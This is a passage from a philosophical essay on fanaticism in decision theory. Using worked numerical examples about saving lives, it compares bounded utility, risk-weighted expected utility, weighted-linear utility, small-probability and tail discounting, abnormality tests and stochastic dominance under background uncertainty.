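The 1% option has the highest score. The scores are easier to interpret when converted into lives, using each gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. For this chooser, the certainty equivalent is almost 10 lives saved for the 1% option and a thousandth of a life for the one-in-a-billion option. A bigger prize would barely help, because a trillion lives already bring her utility within a millionth of its ceiling.

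Many people would find this verdict sensible. Kosonen (2022) even argues in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded, which is true if the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many possible prizes.

### How high a ceiling

The ranking of the options depends heavily on the number 1,000,000 in the formula, and nothing about saving lives gives a reason to choose that number over another. Let h be the number of lives that takes utility halfway to its ceiling, so that u(n) = n / (n + h). The safe option ranks first if h is below 110, the 1% option if h is between 110 and about 10 billion, and the one-in-a-billion option if h is higher. Someone who set h at the world's present population of about 8 billion would narrowly reject the one-in-a-billion option, but would take it if they doubled h.

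Kosonen's dialogue *Pascal's Hell* shows that someone with a bounded utility function can still accept a terrible gamble for a tiny chance of a great good. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. On heads, Satan will create a million times Graham's number of happy planets, a number far too large to write out. On tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which Satan will make the same offer again. The chance that heads ever comes up before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable is one in Graham's number. Pascal maximises expected utility and accepts. Kosonen notes that he could still accept with a bounded utility function, as long as its ceiling was high enough and its floor low enough.

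A person who wants to refuse such offers therefore needs a fairly low limit on utility and a reason for it. One possible reason is that value itself has a limit. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams for the classic argument that extra years of one's own life would eventually stop being worth having. They doubt this, and the same claim about saving other people is harder to believe. If the value of lives has no limit but the chooser's utility does, the limit on utility can only represent a great deal of risk aversion.

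### A second of misery

How much risk aversion this takes is clearest when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person whose utility would be extremely close to its ceiling if she had another 10¹⁰ years of happy life. She has to choose between two prospects that depend on a fair coin:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
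| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

B offers 10⁷⁰ times as many happy years as A if the coin lands heads. But A's years already bring her so close to the upper bound on her utility that the extra ones add almost nothing. One more second of misery lowers her utility by more than those extra years raise it, so she prefers A.

The numbers needed for this result depend on the curve. Suppose the function above applies to years instead of lives, and a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good. Then B's extra years add about 10⁻⁴ to utility on heads, while the extra second lowers it by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on tails, so B is better. But if A offered 10²⁰ happy years, B's extra years would add only 10⁻¹⁴, and A would be better. If h were higher, this would still happen, but only at larger numbers of years.

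She would get an even chance of a happy life either way, and choosing A protects only one second. So, as with the raffle, she can't say that she is protecting something enormous.

To avoid negative fanaticism too, she would need a lower bound on her utility, which would make her eager to gamble when the outcomes are bad. Suppose n deaths are as bad as saving n lives is good, so their utility is −n / (n + 1,000,000). A certain loss of a billion lives then has a utility of −0.999, and a 99.8% chance of losing 10¹⁵ lives has an expected utility of −0.998. She would therefore accept a 99.8% chance of a disaster a million times worse for a 0.2% chance that nobody dies. Beckstead and Thomas find this attitude even less plausible than extreme caution about good outcomes.

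### Lingering doubt about the past

Bounded utility can also favor long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, life in Utopia is extremely good for everyone, and historians have good evidence that it always was, but they can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. A broad project would give a modest benefit to everyone alive if the records are accurate. A narrow project would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are false.

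Suppose the utility function applies to the total value of the world, measured in good lives. If the records are accurate, the total is 100 billion. If they are false, which has a probability of one in 1,000, the horrors of the past cancel out the good and the total is about zero. The broad project would give 10 billion people a benefit worth a hundredth of a life each, and the narrow project would give the same benefit to 10,000 people. The expected gains in utility are

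- broad project: 0.999 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁸
- narrow project: 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The narrow project scores ten times higher, although it would probably help nobody and, if it did help, would reach only a millionth as many people. When the world is already very good, further benefits barely raise utility, so the chooser focuses on the unlikely case in which the world is worse than it seems. This should disturb someone who adopted a ceiling on utility because she disliked betting on remote possibilities.

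She could apply the curve only to the good her own choice adds, which would make the broad project a much better option. But her ranking would then depend on more than the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which is also the drawback of the theory Barrett favours. Kosonen adds that if the value of an outcome is the sum of its value for each person, a bounded theory sometimes favours a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some people.

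### Weighting the chances instead

Many people refuse long shots because they dislike the risk, not because they doubt the value of the prize. The philosopher Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, worries that a single utility curve can't represent this attitude properly. Her example is Bob, who values a second $50 as much as the first but would still rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. To account for this preference, expected utility theory has to give him a curve that bends downward, as if he valued the second $50 less than the first.

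The curve then gives implausible results at higher stakes, as Buchak illustrates with a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Imagine a woman whose utility function for money never bends upward and who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she was. A dollar at the top of that $210 range must be worth at most ten elevenths as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. Since this holds at every level of wealth, each extra $210 reduces the value of a further dollar by at least one eleventh, so her utility has a ceiling. Rabin proves that she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. Hardly anyone would refuse all of these larger bets, though many people would refuse the small one.

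Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility theory, gives the attitude to risk a function of its own. The risk function r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and a higher probability never gets a lower weight. If a gamble gives x₂ with probability p and a worse outcome x₁ otherwise, then

risk-weighted expected utility = u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

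The chooser starts with the utility of the worst outcome she could get and adds the possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is averse to risk, and an even chance of improvement has a weight of only a quarter.

When there are more than two outcomes, she goes up through them one at a time. Each step up has a weight of r(q), where q is the chance of getting at least that far. Suppose a gamble saves one person with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4 and four with probability 1/4. If utility is the number of lives saved, its expected utility is 2. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted expected utility is

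1 + (1/2)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 2 = 1.375.

The theory allows the common choices in Allais's problem. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to pounds, a 19% chance of £1,200 scores 43.3 and a 20% chance of £1,000 scores 40. If both options also pay £1,000 on red, which has an 80% chance, the 20% option becomes a certain £1,000 and scores 1,000. The other option is still a gamble and scores less, at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200 = 987.3.

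With the same risk function, and utility equal to lives saved, the three options score:

- safe option: 1
- 1% option: 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1
- one-in-a-billion option: (10⁻⁹)² × 10¹² = 10⁻⁶

The safe option scores much higher. But this chooser is still a fanatic, because she would give up the certain rescue if the long shot offered 10¹⁹ lives at the same odds. The long shot would then score 10⁻¹⁸ × 10¹⁹ = 10.

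The same is true of any risk function that gives some weight to every positive probability. A chance p of y beats x for sure whenever u(y) is greater than u(x) / r(p), and if utility has no ceiling, some y is good enough. Risk weighting makes the required prize larger, but only bounded utility can rule out such a prize. Beckstead and Thomas point out that risk aversion, which the risk function already represents, could no longer explain the ceiling. The ceiling would have to mean that the value of the prizes is itself limited.

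The exception is a risk function that is exactly zero for some positive probabilities. At the extreme, r(p) is zero unless p is 1, and the chooser picks the gamble whose worst outcome is best. She would save one person for certain rather than take a 99.9% chance of saving a billion. A less drastic function, zero only for very small probabilities, would amount to ignoring those probabilities.

### Averse to what?

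Risk aversion can even make a long shot more attractive. The scores above count only the lives each option saves, so the worst outcome is saving nobody. Suppose instead that the trillion future people will almost certainly exist anyway, and the one-in-a-billion option removes a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. The option then raises the probability that they exist from 1 − 10⁻⁹ to 1. With r(p) = p², this raises the weight on their existence by about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the option is worth 2,000 lives, twice its expected value.

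The difference comes from how likely success was before the improvement. Squaring the probability makes a small rise count for almost nothing when success is very unlikely, and for about twice its size when success is nearly certain. People who are averse to risk buy insurance because they put a high value on removing the last bit of doubt.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* finds a similar split among real charities. Its model compares work on global health and animal welfare with projects to prevent existential catastrophes, which would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Under Buchak's theory, applied to the state of the whole world, the projects to prevent catastrophes were at least five times as cost-effective as anything else if their effects lasted at least 10,000 years. But when risk weighting was applied to the difference a donation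 makes, even slight risk aversion made the riskier of these projects look worse than doing nothing, because they would probably achieve nothing and might do harm.

On the difference-making version, someone who would give up a certain rescue of 10 people only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 would support none of the existential projects. The chooser with r(p) = p² is even more cautious and would need a 10% chance. These results depend on guesses about how often the projects succeed and how long their effects last. The split between the two versions is less surprising, because it follows from how risk weighting treats small changes in probability near 0 and near 1.

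### Whether risk aversion is rational

Buchak defends risk aversion as part of choosing means to one's ends. She thinks that knowing how much one values each outcome, and how likely each option is to bring it about, isn't enough to settle the choice. Two people might agree on every value and every probability, yet one might pursue her aims by making sure of something decent while the other tries for something great. Expected utility theory allows only one strategy, which is to go by the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by probability. Buchak thinks the theory's defenders have to explain why everyone must adopt that strategy.

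Their usual explanation is an axiom that Buchak replaces with a weaker one. On a fair coin flip, someone with r(p) = p² gives the worse outcome a weight of 3/4 and the better outcome 1/4, so she would give up as many as three lives in the better outcome to save one more in the worse. If tails has the better outcome, she would trade lives on tails for lives on heads. But if we add enough lives to heads to make it the better outcome, she will refuse the same trade.

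The orthodox axiom, Unrestricted Tradeoff Consistency, rules this out. Roughly, it requires that if two changes make up for the same loss in one gamble, they do so in every gamble. Buchak requires this only among gambles in which the possible events have the same order from worst to best. She compares the chooser to someone who would take $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the other way round. Another of Buchak's axioms ensures that the chooser thinks the coin is fair whichever side has the worse outcome, so she isn't being pessimistic.

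Pettigrew (2015) objects that none of this requires a new theory, because the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. A familiar way to attempt this is to describe the outcomes in more detail. In Allais's problem, winning nothing after turning down a certain £1,000 may be worse than winning nothing in a bet that would probably have failed anyway. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the common choices no longer violate independence.

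That may be a fair account of disappointment, but it doesn't seem to describe Bob, who need not expect to feel anything in particular about losing. It also wouldn't prevent fanaticism. A person who gave a fixed negative value to the regret of passing up a guaranteed rescue would still take the gamble if the prize were large enough.

Stefánsson (2018) defends risk aversion against the stronger charge that it is irrational. His example is a moderately risk-averse person who turns down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. He presents what he considers the best argument against her and shows that it relies on an assumption that people who think risk aversion can be rational should already doubt. Buchak's theory is still open to other criticisms, and it has a consequence that even cautious people may find odd.

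### Weights that depend on the stakes

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, object that Buchak's theory violates Betweenness, the principle that a person who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them.

The chooser with r(p) = p² is indifferent between saving 25 people for certain and an even chance of saving 100, since (1/2)² × 100 = 25. Now let another fair coin decide which of these she gets. She then has a 1/4 chance of saving 100 people, a 1/2 chance of saving 25, and a 1/4 chance of saving nobody. The score is

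(3/4)² × 25 + (1/4)² × 75 = 18.75.

She would rather save 19 people for certain than toss a coin between two options that she considers as good as saving 25.

Williamson and Bottomley also complain that neither expected utility theory nor Buchak's lets the attitude to risk itself depend on the stakes. In Buchak's theory, an even chance of improvement has the same weight whether the prize is loose change or millions of dollars. They propose instead a new interpretation of weighted-linear utility theory, whose mathematics already had a section in a book by Fishburn (1988). Each outcome has a weight w as well as a value v, and the value of a gamble is

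(p₁w₁v₁ + p₂w₂v₂ + …) / (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …).

This is an average in which some outcomes count for more than their probability. Rethink Priorities explains that these weights depend on how good or bad an outcome is, whereas the weights in Buchak's theory depend on where it ranks among the possible results. A risk-averse chooser gives better outcomes less weight. Her preferences satisfy Betweenness, because a mixture of two gambles with the same weighted average has that average too.

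Whether this theory avoids fanaticism depends on how fast the weights fall. Suppose an outcome that saves up to a million people has a weight of 1, and an outcome that saves a larger number, v, has a weight of 1,000,000 / v. When no outcome saves more than a million people, the chooser maximises the expected number saved. But an outcome that saves a trillion people has a weight of one millionth, so the one-in-a-billion option is worth 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 0.001 lives. (The formula also divides by the total weight, which is almost exactly 1.) A larger prize would not make the option worth noticeably more.

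The weights could also fall more slowly, for instance as 1,000 / √v for outcomes above a million lives. Then the one-in-a-billion option is about as good as the safe option, and raising its prize makes it better. The table gives certainty equivalents in lives.

| Rule | Safe option | 1% option | One-in-a-billion option | Same odds, 10¹⁹ lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
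| Bounded utility, n / (n + 1,000,000) | 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 10 |
| Weighted, 1,000,000 / v | 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weighted, 1,000 / √v | 1 | 10 | 1 | about 3,200 |

For this kind of gamble, the weighted theory avoids fanaticism only if weight times value has a ceiling. The ceiling limits how much the gamble can be worth, as a bound on utility would, but the chooser can still value a certain rescue in proportion to the number of people it saves, however large that number is. With the faster-falling weights, she also gives the St Petersburg gamble a finite value of about 21 lives.

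She is still timid, as anyone with transitive preferences who rejects fanaticism must be. With these weights, a chance p of saving any number of people, however large, is worth less than saving 1,000,000 × p / (1 − p) lives for certain. When p is 99.9%, that limit is 999 million lives, so she would rather save a billion people for certain than take a 99.9% chance of saving everyone who could ever live. In the coin toss, if A offered 10²⁰ happy years and B offered 10⁸⁰, she too would choose A to avoid one more second of misery.

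## Ignoring very small probabilities

Bounded utility and risk weighting change how a chooser ranks ordinary gambles as well as long shots. Small-probability discounting is more targeted. The chooser still maximises expected value, but treats every probability below some threshold as zero or nearly zero. If the threshold is one in a million and smaller probabilities count as zero, the safe option and the 1% option keep their scores of 1 and 10, but the one-in-a-billion option falls from 1,000 to 0. The chooser therefore picks the 1% option, however large the one-in-a-billion prize is.

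### From Bernoulli to Monton

The idea is almost as old as the St Petersburg gamble. Nicolaus Bernoulli first described the gamble with a die and a prize that doubles with every throw before the first six. In a letter of February 1714, translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), he noticed that anyone who paid the game's calculated value would always lose. He concluded that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they could pay.

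The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had a different explanation, that huge sums of money bring little extra pleasure. Bernoulli replied in 1728 that a sensible person refuses to pay 20 coins for the gamble because he is practically certain to lose by it. He even worked out a threshold from this refusal. Suppose the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, depending on when a coin first lands heads. Someone who won't pay 20 coins must think it impossible to win that much. The next prize above 20 is 32, and the chance of winning 32 or more is 1/32, so he treats any chance of 1/32 or less as zero. For him the gamble is worth

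½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + 1/16 × 8 = 2 coins.

Bernoulli wasn't satisfied with this, because he could see no reason to count a chance of 1/100 as nothing if a chance of 1/99 counts for something. Cramer answered that he could at least ask himself how much wealth he had a use for, but could never say at what point a probability becomes zero.

Later writers proposed thresholds below which a probability can be ignored. Kosonen reports that the naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet based theirs on risks of death that nobody worries about. The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed a far lower threshold in 2019, though he thinks people may set their own within reason.

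| Proposal | Threshold | Basis | Choice among the three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | 1 in 32 | refusing to pay 20 coins | safe option |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | 1% option |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | the difference in that chance between ages 37 and 47 | 1% option |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | personal judgement | one-in-a-billion option |

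Monton's threshold is just high enough to dismiss the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue, whom Pascal gives a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. Monton's main argument for having a threshold is that people who maximise expected utility can end up needlessly poor or close to death after taking gambles they were almost sure to lose.

Nicholas Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) defends the weaker view that rational people may ignore small probabilities but don't have to. Smith argues that nobody can act with infinite precision, so any rule for practical decisions must allow some margin of error. In his view, ignoring outcomes whose probability is below a suitable threshold stays within that margin.

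A threshold also gives a value to gambles that otherwise have none. The Pasadena game uses the same coin tosses as the St Petersburg gamble. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Her expected winnings are

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

The sum of this infinite series depends on the order in which we add the terms, and the game doesn't specify an order. But if she ignores outcomes less likely than one in a million, only the first 19 terms remain, and they add up to about 72 cents in any order.

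### When every outcome is improbable

In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, the chooser assumes that outcomes with probabilities below the threshold won't happen and maximises expected value among the rest. But sometimes every outcome is below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a prospect that gives some length of happy life between zero and one year, chosen at random. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so the chooser ignores them all and has no outcomes left from which to calculate an expected value.

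The verdict can also depend on how finely we describe an outcome. An even chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold if "ten happy years" is a single outcome. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. If we count each way as a separate outcome, the chooser ignores them all and becomes indifferent to the offer.

Kosonen suggests treating outcomes with the same utility as the same outcome. This solves the problem of the ten years if every version is equally good, but it leaves other cases unsolved. For example, a wheel might have ten million equally likely numbers. Half of them win the player a cup of coffee, and each of the others kills a different number of people, from one to five million. Each disaster has a different utility, so it counts as a separate outcome with a probability of one in ten million. Someone who ignores probabilities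 below one in a million would therefore ignore all five million disasters and spin the wheel for the coffee.

In 2016, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected to ignoring small probabilities. As Kaczmarek summarises the objection, people who do this will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward, and will also pass up long shots worth taking.

Naive Discounting also implies that a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is no better than no ticket. The obvious repair is to let improbable outcomes break ties, but Kosonen points out that this doesn't prevent every conflict with dominance. Consider two prospects that depend on a fair coin:

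| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 happy years | 2 happy years |
| B | 10 happy years | a random length between 0 and 1 year |

A is just as good as B on heads and better on tails. But the chooser ignores every exact length that B could give on tails, so she values B as if the coin were certain to land heads. B scores 10 and A scores 6, so the tie-breaking rule doesn't apply.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists further problems with excluding improbable possibilities. Someone who excludes a risk doesn't care whether it gets much smaller or whether the possible harm gets much worse. They also refuse every bet on the excluded possibility, however generous the odds.

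### Small risks that add up

Suppose a plant manager can skip a safety check each time a valve opens. Skipping the check saves a minute but has a one-in-two-million chance of causing an explosion that kills 1,000 people. With a threshold of one in a million, she skips it. The valve opens 1,000 times a day, and the chance of at least one explosion in n openings is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)ⁿ.

The risk comes to 0.05% in a day, 17% in a year and 84% in ten years. If she had made one decision for the whole day, the risk would have been 500 times her threshold and she would have counted it.

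She therefore needs a rule for grouping her decisions, and it isn't obvious what the rule should be. A government that ignores probabilities below one in ten million would count the one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact when planning for the century. It would ignore the same risk in its annual budget, because the risk for a single year is a hundred times smaller.

Grouping is harder still when the decisions belong to different people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid on course for the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. Suppose there are five million systems, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance. If all the operators fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%, but nobody fires if each operator ignores her own tiny chance.

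The operators could ask what they can achieve together. But then what each operator should do depends on how many others there are, even if the others are far away and she can't influence them. A lone operator with the same chance of success would have to let the asteroid hit.

Regulators have thresholds too, and a risk small enough to ignore is usually called *de minimis*. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as the upper limit of "broadly acceptable" risk to an individual. If the whole British population faced that risk, about 70 people would die of it each year. The regulator still expects firms to take reasonable precautions below the limit, so it uses the threshold mainly to decide which risks deserve its attention. Small-probability discounting goes much further, because it assigns no benefit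 to even the cheapest precaution against a risk below the threshold.

### Trimming the tails

Beckstead and Thomas repair the worst of these faults with a version they call tail discounting. Instead of asking how probable each outcome is, the chooser puts a prospect's outcomes in order from worst to best and disregards the two ends:

- An outcome is in the left tail if the chance of getting it or something worse is below the threshold.
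- An outcome is in the right tail if the chance of getting it or something better is below the threshold.

She compares prospects by their expected value assuming neither tail occurs, and uses the tails only to break ties. A now beats B, 6 years to about 5.25. She also refuses to spin the wheel, because only the nine worst disasters are in the left tail. Among the three options, she still chooses the 1% option, because the trillion lives are in the right tail.

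Tail discounting is an extreme case of Buchak's theory, in which the risk function is almost flat near 0 and 1 and a straight line in between. Beckstead and Thomas note that some arguments for her theory therefore also support tail discounting.

The main drawback of tail discounting appears near the threshold. Suppose one prospect creates 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold, and another creates a single good life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher. Under tail discounting, the first prospect is no better than the second. A chooser with bounded utility is this cautious only when the smaller prize already brings her close to her upper bound, whereas a tail discounter can be this cautious about prizes of any size. The result is worse for harms, because 10⁸⁰ lives of misery with a probability just below the threshold would be no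 worse than one such life with a probability just above it.

Tail discounting also doesn't rule out long shots just above the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the chooser would give up a guaranteed rescue for a 1.1-in-a-million chance of saving a hundred million people. This is hardly an improvement if the aim was to avoid sacrificing people for a remote hope. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold would exclude all the objectionable long shots and no others. They suggest that a vague threshold might help, because it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

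Monton calls the practice of ignoring very small probabilities "Nicolausian discounting", after Nicolaus Bernoulli. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, so a discounter needs a procedure for deciding when to ignore such outcomes and when to count them. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of the orthodox theory or makes preferences cyclic.

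Tail discounting can itself give fanatical verdicts. Suppose there is a two-in-a-million chance that someone else will save 10¹³ people whatever the chooser does. The chance that at least a trillion people survive is then above the threshold, so a trillion is no longer in the right tail. The one-in-a-billion option now adds its full 1,000 lives to the expected value, and the chooser takes it.

She could avoid this by comparing options two at a time and ignoring any improbable state of the world in which they differ. But this leads to cycles. Take another wheel with ten million numbers and the following plans:

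- Plan 0 saves 1,000 people whatever number comes up.
- Plan 1 saves nobody on number 1. On every other number, it saves the 1,000 people and cures one headache.
- Plan 2 saves nobody on numbers 1 and 2. On every other number, it saves the 1,000 people and cures two headaches.

Each later plan cures one more headache than the plan before it but loses 1,000 lives on one more number. The chooser ignores that loss, so she prefers each plan to the one before. But Plan 9,999,999 saves people on only one number out of ten million, so she prefers Plan 0 to it.

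Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help, because it brings back either the fanatical verdicts or the cycles. This makes discounting much less attractive as a way out of the trilemma, because anyone willing to give up transitivity could refuse the devil's last ticket without ignoring any probabilities.

### Paying for what was free

Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that a tail discounter can also lose out over a series of choices. For example, she might hold a ticket with a one-in-100,000 chance of letting her choose between the safe option and the 1% option. With a threshold of one in a million, she would choose the 1% option if the ticket won.

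Before the draw, she prefers the safe option. If she will choose the 1% option after winning, the ticket has only a one-in-ten-million chance of saving anyone, which she ignores, whereas if she will choose the safe option, it has a one-in-100,000 chance, which she counts. Since she can foresee that she will choose the 1% option, she would pay a little now to have it removed. But she could get the same result for free by choosing the safe option after winning.

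This reversal violates the independence axiom, because placing two options inside the same lottery changes which one she prefers. She could resolve in advance to take the safe option and stick to that. But if she held the winning ticket, she would be turning down an option she considers ten times better.

Kosonen examines several ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that this problem undermines the case for discounting small probabilities. Much of her discussion applies to any theory that violates independence, including Buchak's. People who accept Buchak's theory already have to answer the problem, so it gives them no special reason to reject discounting.

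### Ignoring the abnormal instead

Some philosophers have concluded that low probability is the wrong test for whether a possibility can be ignored. In Martin Smith's theory, a person may ignore a possibility if it would be too abnormal given her evidence. His *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* measures abnormality by how much more explanation the possibility would require than its absence. The person removes the states of the world that are too abnormal, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and maximises expected utility. She may instead count every possibility in the ordinary way.

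One of Smith's main motivating examples, taken from Balfour, is a driver choosing between two routes to the shops. The shorter route passes some diplomatic buildings. There is a minute chance that the driver will hit an envoy's car there, stop the envoy from reaching urgent negotiations and so set off a nuclear war. If the driver takes this possibility into account, it could outweigh everything else about the two routes. Smith thinks the driver is allowed to ignore it, because such a chain of events would need a great deal of explaining if it happened.

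Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson object that the theory lets people ignore very serious risks, such as high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith replies that whether we can ignore such a risk depends on the evidence. We could ignore it if the materials had passed thorough tests, because high levels would then need a special explanation. But if we know only that levels are low on average, an unusually high level wouldn't need one, so we can't ignore it, however rare it is.

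They also object that people could ignore risks that would be easy to deal with, such as the early stages of Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms. Smith answers that someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite can reasonably plan a holiday without considering the disease. That seems right about the holiday, but less convincing when a precaution would take almost no effort.

Abnormality also has a problem with risks that add up. Under Smith's formal rules, "one of these things will happen" is only as abnormal as the least abnormal thing on the list. If an explosion at each opening of the valve would be abnormal enough to ignore, then so would an explosion at some point in ten years, even if its probability were 84%. *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (Smith 2026) responds to critics who press the point that risks add up, and argues that reinterpreting the theory avoids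 their criticisms to an extent.

Kaczmarek tests a possibility by how much of our understanding of the world we would have to give up if it came true. His test rules out the stranger's magic but not the warlord's snow in Los Angeles, though he expects Smith's theory to rule out the snow as well.

His first version of the test measured a possibility's average distance from the models of the world that the chooser takes seriously. This went wrong when she was unsure which model was true. Suppose she is 49% confident in one model, 49% in a second and 2% in a third, and ignores any possibility whose average distance is more than 100.

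| Event | Distance on the first model (49%) | Distance on the second model (49%) | Distance on the third model (2%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.5 |
| E2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.0 |
| E3 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.5 |

She may ignore E1 and E3 and therefore treat E2 as certain, even though E2 fits well only with a model she thinks is almost certainly false.

Kaczmarek therefore revised the test so that an event is outlandish only if it happens solely in models that she hardly believes and that together get a tiny share of her confidence. This handles the example, but someone still has to decide how tiny the share must be, which is Bernoulli's difficulty about 1/99 and 1/100.

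Neither test removes fanaticism when the odds are well founded. If the one-in-a-billion option depended on a fair draw from a billion tickets, drawing the winning ticket would need no more explanation than drawing any other, and it would fit our best understanding of the world. A person who used either test would therefore have to count the trillion lives, and if she otherwise maximised expected value, she would let the one person die.

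## Comparing options against an uncertain world

Every rule so far that rejects the one-in-a-billion option has had problems elsewhere. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a rule that permits the option without always requiring it. A person may choose any option unless another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Almost no decision theorists deny that choosing a dominated option is a mistake, but Tarsney makes the bolder claim that choosing an undominated option never is.

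If we count only the lives each option saves, none of the three dominates another. The safe option has the best chance of saving at least one person, the 1% option has the best chance of saving at least 1,000, and only the one-in-a-billion option could save a trillion. The rule therefore allows all three.

This rule seems too lenient, because it would also allow someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates the other, and uses dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. Even the backup needs care, since Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, gives counterexamples to the usual formulation when values are infinite or incommensurable. Tarsney responds to the charge of leniency by arguing that his rule becomes much stricter once we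 take the rest of the world into account.

### Adding background uncertainty

Background uncertainty is uncertainty about how much good and bad there is in the parts of the world that the choice doesn't affect, such as the lives of past people and animals, and of any beings in distant galaxies. Someone who cares about the total value of the world has to compare her options by the totals they might lead to, without knowing the total she is starting from.

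In one of Tarsney's examples, a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death, a chance p of saving two people, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25. Without background uncertainty, the gamble never dominates doing nothing, because it might kill someone. But suppose the chooser is 95% sure that the value she can't affect lies within 500 lives of her best guess, and her uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak and tails that shrink by the same proportion with each step outward. The gamble then dominates doing nothing whenever p is above about 0.2523, so even with this little uncertainty she must follow expected value almost exactly.

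The same method works for the three options. Tarsney doesn't discuss them, and the distribution here is an assumption chosen for illustration. Let the unaffected value follow a Laplace distribution with scale b, so that half the probability lies within about 0.7b of the centre. To compare saving one life for certain with a chance p of saving V lives:

1. Pick any total value t. Saving one life makes the difference to reaching t only if the rest of the world falls short of t by no more than one life.
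2. The long shot makes the difference only if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by no more than V lives.
3. The long shot dominates if its chance of making the difference is at least as high as the safe option's for every t, and higher for some t.
4. The hardest totals for the long shot are those below the centre of the distribution, where the probability is densest just under t. There, the chance of falling short by no more than k lives is proportional to 1 − e^(−k/b).

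So the long shot dominates one sure life when

p(1 − e^(−V/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/b).

The 1% option meets this condition once b exceeds about 100 lives, and the one-in-a-billion option meets it once b reaches about a billion. A similar calculation shows that the one-in-a-billion option dominates the 1% option once b reaches about 10 billion.

| Scale of the uncertainty, b | Options that no other option dominates |
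|---|---|
| Below about 100 lives | all three |
| About 100 to 10 billion lives | 1% option and one-in-a-billion option |
| Above about 10 billion lives | one-in-a-billion option |

If the 1% option weren't available, the chooser could still take the safe option until b reached about a billion.

The one-in-a-billion option appears in every row because no option can dominate another that has a higher finite expected value. Tarsney's rule therefore can't support the view that it is wrong to let the one person die. At most, it permits saving her.

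The left side of the condition can't exceed p, however large V is. If p is below about 1/b, then, no prize is large enough for the long shot to dominate, so the chooser may refuse it. If b is a million lives, someone who could save one person for certain may always refuse a chance of less than about one in a million, and someone who could save 1,000 for certain may refuse any chance below about one in 1,000. Tarsney proves more generally that an option with a higher expected value comes to dominate given enough background uncertainty, but that more uncertainty is needed as its advantage comes to depend on smaller probabilities of larger prizes.

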